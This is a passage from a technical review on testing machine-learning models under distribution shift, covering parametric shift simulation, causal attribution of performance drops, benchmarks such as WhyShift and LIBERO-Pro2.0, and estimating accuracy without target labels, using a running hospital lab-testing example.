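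The s-value can be misleading, as the fourth of Anscombe's data sets shows. Ten of its eleven points have the same input value, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. The s-value is still 0, the most stable result possible, because the eleventh point lies above all the others, so no reweighting can make the slope zero. Yet one new observation at the eleventh point's input value could change the slope completely.

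Gupta and Rothenhäusler ran into the same limit in an experiment on wine quality. They wanted to use data on red wines to estimate relationships in white wines, and had to add some white wines to the source data to make reweighting possible. Adding only 1% of the white wines did little to improve one of the two estimates they examined. Blanchet and colleagues' criterion can create inputs that are missing from the data, but it assumes, without any record to confirm it, that the outcome stays the same when the inputs change.

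An unrecorded variable causes a different problem. Suppose 20 of every 100 healthy patients look ill. Clinicians test all 20 and seven of the other 80, which gives the usual testing rate of 27%. Suppose also that the lab value is above the alarm threshold for half of those who look ill and a fifth of the rest. Among the tested healthy patients, 42% would then cause a false alarm. A tester who reweighted the records to imitate universal testing would predict that figure for all healthy patients, but the true figure is 26%. The prediction is wrong because the tested patients were more likely to look ill than the untested ones, and the records do not include whether a patient looked ill.

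To represent a real change of policy, Z should therefore include whatever clinicians consider when they order a test. In the sepsis experiment, Z contained only sepsis status, age and sex, but clinicians presumably also consider temperature and heart rate, so the worst subsamples may have differed from the full sample in more than the ordering policy.

Even when the data contain the right variables and cases, there may be too few of those cases. With 10,000 patients and a proportion of 5%, the estimate depends on the losses of about 500 people. If the model is 73% accurate on them, the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the full sample, even assuming the tester already knows whom to select. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that regularization may smooth over a small group with high losses, so the estimate can be too optimistic as well as imprecise. Blanchet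 and colleagues found that their measure also varied more from sample to sample as θ₁ increased and the result came to depend on reweighting alone.

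## Simulating a stated change in one mechanism

A hospital often knows things about a coming change that a search for the worst subpopulation cannot use. For example, it may expect its clinicians to order more tests for everybody, but not to start testing healthy patients more often than sick ones. Thams and colleagues express such an expectation as a formula with a few adjustable parameters, then use source data to estimate the model's risk for any values of those parameters.

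### Shifting the log-odds

The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at 50%, 1 at 73% and −1 at 27%, so at the hospital in the running example the log-odds of a test are 1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy. The tester chooses one mechanism, P(W | Z), and adds a shift function to its log-odds η(Z). For test orders this gives

P_δ(test ordered | Z) = σ( η(Z) + shift(Z; δ) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

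The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The other mechanisms stay the same, and δ = 0 gives the source distribution. Using the same shift δ for everyone raises or lowers everyone's probability of being tested. An evaluator can use two numbers to shift the log-odds by different amounts for the sick and the healthy.

The log-odds scale makes changes to rare and common events comparable. Adding ten percentage points to a probability of 60% is a moderate change, but adding ten points to a probability of 0.01% makes the event a thousand times as common. Adding 1 to the log-odds instead raises 60% to about 80% and 0.01% to about 0.03%.

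A parametric robustness set contains every distribution the formula can produce when the size of δ is limited, for instance by requiring ‖δ‖ ≤ λ. The method works for any yes-or-no or categorical variable. For other variables, the mechanism must belong to an exponential family, such as the normal, Poisson or gamma distributions. Under a uniform shift, each overall testing rate corresponds to a single δ, so clinicians can specify a testing rate instead of a change in log-odds. For example, a rise from 50% to 84% corresponds to δ = 2.

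No such set includes universal testing, because a testing probability of 100% would require an infinite shift. A finite shift can bring the probability close to 100%, but testing 99% of healthy people requires a shift of 5.6.

### Reweighting the old patients

One way to estimate the new risk is importance weighting. The mechanisms that stay fixed cancel out of the ratio between the new distribution and the old, which leaves

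R_δ(f) = E_P[ w × loss ], with w = P_δ(W | Z) / P(W | Z)

The tester therefore has to model only the mechanism that changes. The method also needs only the model's loss on each patient, so a hospital could test a vendor's model without access to its internals.

Suppose the hospital raises everyone's log-odds of being tested by 2, so that it tests 95% of the sick and 73% of the healthy. Each healthy patient who was originally tested gets a weight of 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, and each sick patient who was not gets a weight of 0.05/0.27, or about 0.18. Per 1,000 patients, the "sick if tested" rule's 135 false alarms now count as about 365 and its 135 missed cases as about 24, so its accuracy under the new policy is 61.1%.

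*PhysioTRACE* (2026) applies the same kind of weighting to models of physiological recordings. It holds the share of each outcome and each data source fixed and changes only the association between them, which is first as it was in training, then absent, then reversed. At the hospital, those three settings would give the rule an accuracy of 73%, 50% and 27%. *PhysioTRACE* also subtracts a control model's loss of performance from the tested model's, to isolate how much the tested model relies on the association.

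Weighting works well for test orders because no patient's weight can exceed 1/0.27, or 3.7. Weights for a continuous variable have no such limit. Suppose the patients' ages are normally distributed and the tester raises the mean by δ standard deviations. Weighting n patients then gives about as much precision as drawing n / exp(δ²) patients directly from the target, because the few very old patients get very large weights. For 10,000 patients, that is equivalent to about 3,700 at δ = 1, 183 at δ = 2, and one at δ = 3.

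### Approximating the risk by a curve

Thams and colleagues' alternative needs no weights. It describes the risk near the source distribution by its slope and its curvature. For a uniform shift δ,

R_δ(f) ≈ R(f) + δ × G + ½ × δ² × H

where

G = E[ cov(loss, W | Z) ]

H = E[ cov(loss, (W − E[W | Z])² | Z) ]

W is 1 if the patient had a test and 0 otherwise. G is the shift gradient, and H is the shift Hessian. If there are several adjustable numbers, G becomes a list and H becomes a table that also includes the combined effect of changing two of them.

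The covariances compare patients with the same Z. If the model errs more often on those who had a test, G is positive and more testing will raise the risk. H measures whether that effect grows or shrinks as testing increases. The tester estimates both from the source data in three steps.

1. Fit one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts W from Z.
2. For each patient, subtract the predictions from the actual loss and the actual W.
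3. Average the product of the two differences to estimate G, and the product of the first difference and the square of the second to estimate H.

For the "sick if tested" rule, every test of a healthy patient creates an error, so the covariance among the healthy is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197. Every test of a sick patient prevents an error, so the covariance among the sick is −0.197. Because half the patients are sick, the two cancel and G is zero. A small uniform increase in testing therefore does almost no harm.

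The curvature is not zero, because the testing rate soon levels off among sick patients, most of whom already get tests, and climbs faster among healthy patients as it approaches 50%. The covariance in the formula for H is about 0.091 in both groups, so H is also about 0.091.

| Shift in everyone's log-odds | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Exact accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
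|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 61.1% | 54.9% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 55.1% | 32.2% |

The approximation is good for a shift of 1 and poor for a shift of 2. It assumes that the harm keeps accelerating, but the testing rate among the healthy rises more and more slowly once it passes 50%. Under a uniform shift, the rule's accuracy can never fall below 50%, because clinicians always test the sick at a higher rate than the healthy. But the approximated accuracy drops below 50% at a shift of about 2.3 and below zero at about 4.

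Thams and colleagues prove that the approximation's error is at most ½δ² times the largest change in the curvature between the source and the shifted distribution. At a shift of 2, this bound is 23 percentage points, while the actual error is 6 points. The bound is useful for small shifts, but for large ones it is too loose to show whether the approximation has failed.

The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the variable. In a simulation of the laboratory problem, weighting stayed close to the true risk as the ordering policy changed, while the approximation became less accurate. Shifting the patients' average age instead made the weighted estimates vary widely. The variance of weighting grows exponentially with δ², while that of the approximation grows in proportion to δ⁴ for large shifts.

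### Ruling out absurd policies

The formula makes it easier to discuss which policies are plausible. Thams and colleagues illustrate this with their full predictor, which uses both lab values and test orders and is 75% accurate on the source data.

They first allow any testing policy, and the worst accuracy is 16%, at a hospital that tests all of the healthy and none of the sick. Next they require the change in the log-odds of being tested to differ by at most 1 between the sick and the healthy. This raises the worst accuracy to 50%, but at a hospital that tests nobody. Finally they require the same change in log-odds for everyone and let the overall testing rate fall from 50% to no lower than 30%, which raises the worst accuracy to 69%.

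A vendor could abuse this process by narrowing the set until the figure looks good. But each restriction is a claim about clinical practice that a buyer can check, such as "testing will not fall below 30%". Few buyers could dispute a subpopulation of 54%.

The choice of performance measure also affects which shift counts as the worst. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) found that, in real data on the allocation of scarce resources, the worst shift by one measure often differed considerably from the worst by another.

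### Thirty-one ways to change a face

A tester could try many values if there were only one or two adjustable numbers, but Thams and colleagues' main experiment has 31. They used a neural network to generate artificial faces from nine yes-or-no attributes, such as "male", "young", "bald" and "wearing lipstick", and trained a classifier to predict gender from the image alone. The 31 numbers change how common the other eight attributes are in different groups, such as baldness among older women. The researchers required ‖δ‖ ≤ 2 and searched for the most harmful combination, using 1,000 images at a time. Because the faces were artificial, the researchers could then generate new ones under the chosen shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy.

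Over 100 repetitions, the shifts found with the approximation lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, compared with 88.9% for those found with importance weights. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the repetitions and took 0.01 seconds, while weighting took 2.14 seconds. In one typical case, the shift it found lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. That shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%, which suggests that the classifier relied on these features.

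The search with weights also underestimated the model's accuracy under the shift it selected, giving 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. A search over many weighted estimates tends to pick a shift that looks bad by chance, because a few misclassified images happen to get large weights. Weighted estimates were much more accurate when the researchers used them only to evaluate shifts that the approximation had found.

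| Limit on ‖δ‖ | True accuracy under the shift found by approximation | Estimated by approximation | Estimated by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Searching with the approximation and evaluating with weights is therefore sensible, at least when the changing variables are yes-or-no attributes, as they are here. The search may still miss the worst case. At a limit of 10, the weighted search predicted an accuracy of 13.0% for the shifts it found. The true accuracy under those shifts was 59.6%, which is still lower than the 64.8% in the table.

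The set contains only changes in how often attributes occur together, so it leaves out changes such as a new camera, which would alter how a bald man's photograph looks. Thams and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the stated shifts omit important real changes, because the worst-case figure will be too optimistic. They add that a small worst-case error does not show that a model is free of other problems, such as an implicit reliance on race in medical images.

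### Choosing the right mechanism

The mathematics works just as well for a factor that matches no real process, so the tester needs causal knowledge to choose one that a policy can change without changing the others.

Suppose half of the healthy patients are old, and clinicians test 44% of the old and 10% of the young, so the testing rate among the healthy is the usual 27%. If a tester leaves age out of Z and raises that rate to 73%, the share of old people among the healthy can rise from 50% to 70%, because tested patients are mostly old, even though no ordering policy could change that share. Z may also include variables that the old policy ignored, which lets the tester simulate a policy that takes age into account for the first time. Z must not include consequences of the test order, such as the lab result.

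In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage the wrong choice can do. Their model predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because users listen less or because a database fault replaces it with zeros. The researchers simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cancellations that are correct with the share of actual cancellations the model predicts. Importance weighting treats the change as a real change in users. Optimal transport, as they applied it, changes the recorded values but keeps each user's outcome.

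| What changed | Error if one assumes no change in F1 | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for the change it assumes but worse than doing nothing for the other. After the database fault, weighting gave more influence to users who had actually stopped listening, although many users with zeros were still active and unlikely to leave. No one can distinguish the two causes from the recorded activity alone, so Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the steps that produce the records, such as whether a database lookup succeeded.

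A tester can also generate new cases instead of reweighting old ones, which relies even more heavily on causal assumptions. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) fitted a causal model to a survey on mental health among technology workers. They gradually weakened the model's link between saying that mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment, and tested a classifier that predicts who has sought treatment. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell below their chosen limit of 70% when the link was about 35% weaker.

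Repeating the simulation 50 times gave a 95% interval from 21% to 44%, and Lafrance and colleagues treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The interval may be too narrow because it reflects chance in the generated data but not errors in the fitted causal model. That model assumes linear equations, no causal loops and no unrecorded common causes, and some of its links may be wrong if such causes exist. The researchers report that the result changed little when they tried different causal graphs. This is reassuring, but it does not test all of the assumptions.

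### Changing the mechanism itself

With a robot simulator, the tester does not need to estimate a mechanism from records, because the simulator's program defines it. The tester can move a camera or delay a command, leave everything else unchanged, and run the task again. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed only a simulated robot's hardware and set-up, at five levels of severity for each kind of change. Training on visual changes did not help the robot models with faults that left the camera images unchanged, so robustness to one mechanism again did not carry over to another.

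In the hospital example, the new policy is in place before the patient arrives, but a robot's surroundings can also change during a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates 22 kinds of change made before the task starts from 20 kinds made while the robot is working. It tested 17 robot models on eight tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The table gives the success rates of five of the models.

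| Robot model | No change | Average over changes made before the task | Average over changes made during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

FastWAM beats π0.5 when nothing changes but loses to it under both kinds of change. The last two columns average over different faults, so they do not show that changes made during a task are easier, and comparing similar changes is more informative. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the place where it had to put an object moved before the task, and in 29.2% when it moved during the task. The order reversed when the camera was displaced, with success in 6.3% of attempts if it moved before the task and 60.8% if it moved during the task. A camera displaced from the start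 affects the whole task, whereas one that moves later affects only part of it, and some of the later movements were temporary. Persistence also matters for timing faults, since MolmoAct2 never succeeded under a fixed one but succeeded in about 90% of attempts when the delay was brief.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also combines changes, with less convincing results. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts when the fit between object and container changed, in 92.5% when the object's colour changed, and in 12.5% when both changed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* explains this drop by saying that robustness to single changes does not carry over to combinations. But all five models tested on this combination scored between 9% and 13%, or about one task in eight, and the same happened with two other combinations that included the change in fit. Such similar scores from different models may mean that the combined set-up made most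 of the tasks impossible. Human reviewers checked 1,648 altered tasks for feasibility, but that number is consistent with their having checked only tasks with a single change.

Training on simulated changes can help. After π0.5 was trained on ten kinds of change, its average success on new tasks with the same kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. The gain varied widely between kinds of change. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the robot's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with a displaced camera. A buyer should therefore ask which changes a model was trained on, and test it on others as well.

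A simulator can vary only what its makers programmed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary mass, friction, stiffness or damping. To simulate a dropped object, the program places it at a new spot within the robot's reach instead of letting it fall, so it never rolls off the table or breaks. None of the 42 kinds of change covers a worn gripper that lets wet objects slip.

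## Finding which mechanism caused a drop

A drop in the performance of a model in use is often the first sign of a change that nobody thought to simulate. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large American e-commerce company that used a model to predict which customers would leave. A few months later, when the true outcomes became known, the company discovered that the model did much worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign. A later analysis found two types of shift, including a change in the mix of customers.

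An analysis like this needs labelled cases from both the source and the target. It also assumes the tester has already checked that the drop is real and does not come from different scoring rules or faulty labels.

### Dividing the drop in two steps

Let r_P(x) be the model's average loss on source cases with inputs x, and r_Q(x) its average loss on target cases with the same inputs. The rise in risk is then the sum of two parts:

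due to changed inputs: E_Q[r_P(X)] − E_P[r_P(X)]

due to changed P(Y | X): E_Q[r_Q(X)] − E_Q[r_P(X)]

The calculation first changes the mix of inputs from the source's to the target's, keeping the loss for each input the same. It then keeps the target's mix and replaces the source's losses with the target's.

Suppose the hospital raises everyone's log-odds of being tested by 1, so that it tests 88% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. The error rate of the "sick if tested" rule rises from 26.9% to 31.0%. As before, a new mix of tested and untested patients does not change the error rate by itself, because the rule was equally accurate for both. The two-step version with the test order as the only input therefore assigns the whole 4.1 points to conditional shift.

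The arithmetic is right, but a reader could easily conclude that the disease had changed, when only clinicians' test ordering had. In this example, P(disease | test order) follows by Bayes' rule from the share of patients who are sick and the rates at which clinicians test the sick and the healthy, so it is not itself a mechanism. A new ordering policy changes both how many patients have a test and what having one indicates. "Changed inputs" and "changed P(Y | X)" are statistical components that depend on which variables the model uses. A single mechanism can contribute to both, and either can combine the effects of several mechanisms.

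The result also depends on the order of the steps, and the data give no reason to prefer one order over the other. If the tester changes P(Y | X) first and the mix of inputs second, conditional shift accounts for only 0.8 points and changed inputs for 3.2.

### Comparing only the cases that both have

The two-step version also needs r_P(x) for every input that occurs at the target. If the source data contain only people under 26, we cannot use them to estimate how the model would have done on 60-year-olds. Reversing the order instead requires r_Q(x) for every input that occurs at the source. If the target is a hospital that tests everyone, for example, it has no untested patients from whom to calculate r_Q.

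Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two losses only on inputs that are reasonably common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the source and the target, their shared distribution S has frequencies proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) )

This is zero wherever either frequency is zero. The rise in risk now has three parts.

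| Part | Formula | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | E_S[r_P(X)] − E_P[r_P(X)] | The target has more of the cases that the model already found difficult |
| Changed relation | E_S[r_Q(X) − r_P(X)] | The model does worse on the same inputs than it used to |
| Unfamiliar cases | E_Q[r_Q(X)] − E_S[r_Q(X)] | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source |

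The tester weights the cases using a classifier trained to guess from the inputs whether a case came from the source or the target. With equal numbers of each, every source case gets a weight equal to the predicted probability that it came from the target, and every target case gets a weight equal to the predicted probability that it came from the source. A source case that the classifier gives a 99% probability of being from the source gets a weight of 0.01, and one that it rates equally likely to have come from either gets 0.5. The tester needs enough labelled target cases to evaluate the model, but not enough to train a new one.

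In the hospital example, this method attributes 2.6 points to a changed relation and 1.5 to unfamiliar cases, which here means the larger share of tested patients. These figures are less arbitrary than those from either order of the two-step version, because the comparison of losses favours neither hospital's mix of patients. They still depend on the choice of S, though Cai and colleagues say their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to it. The part attributed to unfamiliar cases can also include the effect of a changed relation, since there are few source cases to compare them with. None of the three parts identifies the ordering policy as the cause.

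### Attributing the drop to mechanisms

The tester needs a causal graph to identify the policy. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and it determines which factors of the joint distribution are mechanisms. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues used such graphs in *Why did the distribution change?* to attribute a change in the data to particular mechanisms. But a large change in the data may not affect a given model's performance. For example, a new laboratory machine could alter every lab value without affecting a model that uses the "sick if tested" rule.

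Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, attribute the change in the model's performance instead.

1. List the mechanisms, one for each variable in the graph.
2. For each combination C of mechanisms, estimate v(C), the change in risk if those mechanisms took their target form and the rest kept their source form. Importance weighting of the source cases provides the estimate.
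3. Imagine switching the mechanisms from source to target one at a time, and record how much the risk changes when each one switches.
4. Average each mechanism's contribution over every possible order.

The average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. With n mechanisms, mechanism d receives

Σ over C without d of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and d) − v(C) ]

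where |C| is the number of mechanisms in C. The contributions add up to the total change in risk, and a mechanism that did not change receives zero. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations, so larger graphs require approximations.

At the hospital, the causal arrow runs from disease to test order, so the mechanisms are P(disease) and P(test ordered | disease). P(disease) did not change, so all 4.1 points of the drop are correctly attributed to test ordering. If the tester draws the arrow the other way, the supposed mechanisms are P(test ordered) and P(disease | test ordered), which are assigned 1.6 and 2.5 points from the same data.

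Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear model, where a shift in X that affects Y and a shift in Y that affects X produce the same change in error. They add that observational data alone generally can't reveal the direction of the arrows, so the tester has to know how the data arise. The method also assumes that every variable in the graph is recorded, that the mechanisms can change independently, and that the target contains nothing that was impossible in the source.

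The choice of graph matters with real data too. Zhang and colleagues studied tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals. They drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists had assigned the labels by looking at the images. With this graph, they attributed most of the lost accuracy to a change in P(X). A tester who drew an arrow from tumour to image would instead count a new staining method as a change in P(X | Y). Both graphs are defensible, since the first describes how the labels arose and the second describes how the tissue arose.

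Even with the right graph, a Shapley value need not equal the effect of any real intervention. In the earlier example, a hospital tests everyone and 73% of its patients are sick, which leaves the rule's accuracy unchanged. If universal testing is introduced first, accuracy falls by 23 points, and the higher share of sick patients then restores it. In the other order, neither change has any effect. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of an 11.6-point loss for test ordering and an equal gain for the share of sick patients. These values are useful because they show two changes that the overall accuracy concealed. But if this hospital went back to its old testing policy, accuracy would stay the same rather than rise by 11.6 points.

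The most practical evidence for the method comes from a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Zhang and colleagues trained it on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some older patients to create a known shift, and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 30%, to age. In response, they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, which improved the score in the South by 10.8%, more than retraining with the 250 Southern patients did. Nobody knows the true causes of the other 70% of the rise, so the experiment cannot show whether the method divided that part correctly.

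*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies Shapley values to models that outline structures in medical images, to separate the effect of a new scanner from that of new instructions for annotators. The main processes in that setting are well understood. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a more cautious approach for settings where they are not. It first tests whether some subgroup has suffered a large drop in performance, then whether a shift in a few named variables explains that drop. It treats each explanation as a hypothesis that may be rejected when tested on the data, so it does not need the full causal graph.

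### What real shifts look like

The largest survey of what causes drops on tabular data is WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They used census and traffic data, mostly comparing one state or city with another, and split each drop by cause using Cai and colleagues' method. The table shows their seven main examples. R² again measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between source and target accuracy, here across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each.

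| Outcome to predict | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed P(Y \| X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Person moved home in the past year | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride lasts over 30 minutes | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Person has public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
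| Road accident is severe | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Person has public health insurance | New York in 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger and mostly older Californians (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Changes in the inputs account for most of the drop only in the comparison over time and the simulated comparison, which are also where source accuracy best predicts target accuracy. Across the benchmark's 169 pairs of source and target, Liu and colleagues attribute most of the large drops to changes in P(Y | X). They give the share as 80% in one place and 87% in another, and they say all 169 pairs lost more than eight points, although the New York pair in the table lost only 6.4. These inconsistencies make the exact share uncertain, but both figures are well over half. In their 2025 revision, which covers eight datasets and 172 pairs,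 they again found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind, and that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

These shares are statistical components, so they don't show that the process determining incomes differs between California and Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables often cause apparent conditional shift. They noticed that the relation between the inputs and income had changed most for college graduates in jobs such as management and education, and guessed that language mattered. When they added a measure of English proficiency to the inputs, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent conditional shift was therefore a change in the distribution of a variable the model lacked. They expect conditional shift to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs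 to label it.

Experiments in the social sciences show a similar pattern. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many research teams repeated the same experiments. They studied estimated effects rather than a model's accuracy, but divided the differences between sites in the same two steps. After they adjusted one site's participants to match another's on the recorded characteristics, the confidence intervals still contained the other site's effect less often than they should have, because part of the difference came from the remaining conditional shift.

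They also found that, on a standardized scale, the conditional shift was often no larger than the covariate shift. A researcher can measure covariate shift without knowing any outcomes at the new site, and can therefore use it to decide how much to widen the interval. This finding is consistent with WhyShift, which measures lost accuracy, because a modest conditional shift can cause most of the loss if the model handles the new mix of inputs well.

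Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler restrict this result to settings that resemble replication projects. When every site follows the same protocol, the remaining differences plausibly come from many small accidents, as in the random model behind calibrated intervals, which affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. A deliberate change may not affect both alike. If the hospital started testing half of the sick and half of the healthy, the share of patients with a test would stay at 50%, so the covariate shift in test orders would be zero. But the chance that a tested patient is sick would fall from 73% to 50%.

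### Choosing a remedy

If accuracy drops because the new data contain a larger share of hard cases that resemble the training data, the developer can often reweight the existing training data and refit the model. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment on data with too many people aged 25 or under. It was 69% accurate on the general population, and reweighting raised that to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, most of the drop came from unfamiliar cases, and reweighting couldn't help because there were no older people in the data to give more weight. Adding people of all ages to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

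A change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome is a reason to look for new variables before collecting a large new dataset. Cai and colleagues left education out of a model trained in West Virginia, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Because they had left the variable out deliberately, the experiment shows that the diagnosis can lead to the right remedy, but not that a missing variable will usually be this easy to identify. A variable that helps with one target may also not help with another. English proficiency helped in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota.

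Making source and target inputs look alike does not fix a changed relation between features and labels. Cai and colleagues examined a method that learns features of satellite images that barely differ between source and target. It reduced the part of the performance drop due to changed features but increased the part due to the changed relation, and it was no more accurate on the target than ordinary training.

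If no new variable restores the old relation, the developer can retrain on labelled target cases, preferably from the groups where the relation changed most. Liu and colleagues found that 250 cases from such a group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than 250 chosen at random. But retraining may not help even when the conditional component is large. After the hospital raises everyone's log-odds of being tested by 1, 64% of tested patients and 19% of untested ones are sick. The best rule based on the test order alone is still "sick if tested", so retraining on any number of new patients would leave the error rate at 31.0%. The best rule that also used the lab values described earlier would have an error rate of about 25%.

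A fault in the data pipeline needs to be repaired, although Leest and colleagues point out that it can look like a conditional shift.

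## Estimating performance before labels arrive

After a change in how its data are produced, a hospital can see immediately whom its clinicians test, but it may not learn who was sick for days or weeks. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, the tester has labelled cases from the source and unlabelled cases from the target. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate a model's accuracy from these, but each works only if the data shifted in the way it assumes.

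### What unlabelled data leave open

Unlabelled target cases reveal P(X) but not P(Y | X). Suppose that 500 of the hospital's latest 1,000 patients had a test, as before. If nothing has changed, the "sick if tested" rule is still 73% accurate. But if clinicians have started choosing whom to test at random, so that half of both the tested and untested patients are sick, the rule is only 50% accurate. The test orders look the same either way, so more unlabelled records would not show which has happened.

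Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no single method can estimate accuracy without target labels under every kind of shift. Even a tester who knows the source distribution and the target inputs perfectly can determine an arbitrary model's target accuracy only by making assumptions strong enough to determine P(Y | X) at the target. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the target.

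*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to models that return a set of plausible answers instead of one. A user might require the set to include "sick" for at least 90% of sick patients. Returning every possible answer always meets this requirement, so the difficulty is keeping the sets small enough to be useful.

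Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 look ill and 800 look well, and the inputs do not distinguish patients within either group. At the first hospital, 100 of those who look ill are sick and nobody else is. At the second, 100 of those who look ill and 100 of those who look well are sick. To cover 90% of the 200 sick patients at the second hospital, the model must include "sick" in its predictions for at least 80 of the 100 sick patients who look well. It cannot tell which patients these are, so it has to include "sick" for about 640 of the 800 who look well. A method without labels must treat both hospitals alike, so it also gives these 640 warnings at the first hospital, where all of them are useless. Han and colleagues prove that some unnecessary warnings of this kind are unavoidable when any shift is possible. They add that the result does not rule out guarantees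 under covariate shift, label shift or other restrictions.

### Which assumptions restore an answer

Suppose instead that the share of patients with a test rises from 50% to 60%. Under covariate shift, 73% of tested patients and 27% of untested ones are still sick, so the tester only has to reweight the two groups. Under label shift, clinicians still test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, so the share of patients who are sick, p, must satisfy

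0.73p + 0.27(1 − p) = 0.60

which gives p = 72%. A third possibility is that half the patients are still sick and clinicians have raised everyone's log-odds of being tested by the same amount.

| Assumption | Patients who are sick | Sick patients missed, per 1,000 | False alarms, per 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 55% | 108 | 162 | 73% |
| Label shift | 72% | 194 | 76 | 73% |
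| More testing, same patients | 50% | 90 | 190 | 72% |

All three assumptions fit the unlabelled data perfectly, and in this example they give almost the same accuracy. But the number of missed patients differs by more than a factor of two between the last two rows. The tester has to choose between the assumptions using knowledge of the hospital, such as whether there is an epidemic or a new testing guideline.

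### Four ways to estimate accuracy

**Importance weighting** assumes covariate shift if the weights depend on inputs, or label shift if they depend on outcomes. It requires every kind of target case to appear in the source data.

**Confidence methods** use the probability a model assigns to its answer. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, and calibrating them on source data does not ensure that they are calibrated on target data. Garg and colleagues therefore use a threshold.

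1. On labelled source cases, find the model's error rate.
2. Choose the confidence threshold that leaves exactly that share of source cases below it.
3. Estimate the error rate on the target as the share of unlabelled target cases below the same threshold.

In their experiments, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the share of predictions below the threshold still equals the error rate after the shift, which can be false for the lab-value rule. Suppose the hospital tests everyone, half the patients are sick, and the model reports the correct probability of disease for each lab value. The model is 69% accurate, so the threshold is set at 61% confidence, because 31% of its predictions fall below that level. Then a badly calibrated machine adds 0.5 to every value. The values now lie further from the cutoff on average,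 so only 28% of predictions fall below the threshold. The method estimates that accuracy has risen to 72%, but it has fallen to 67%.

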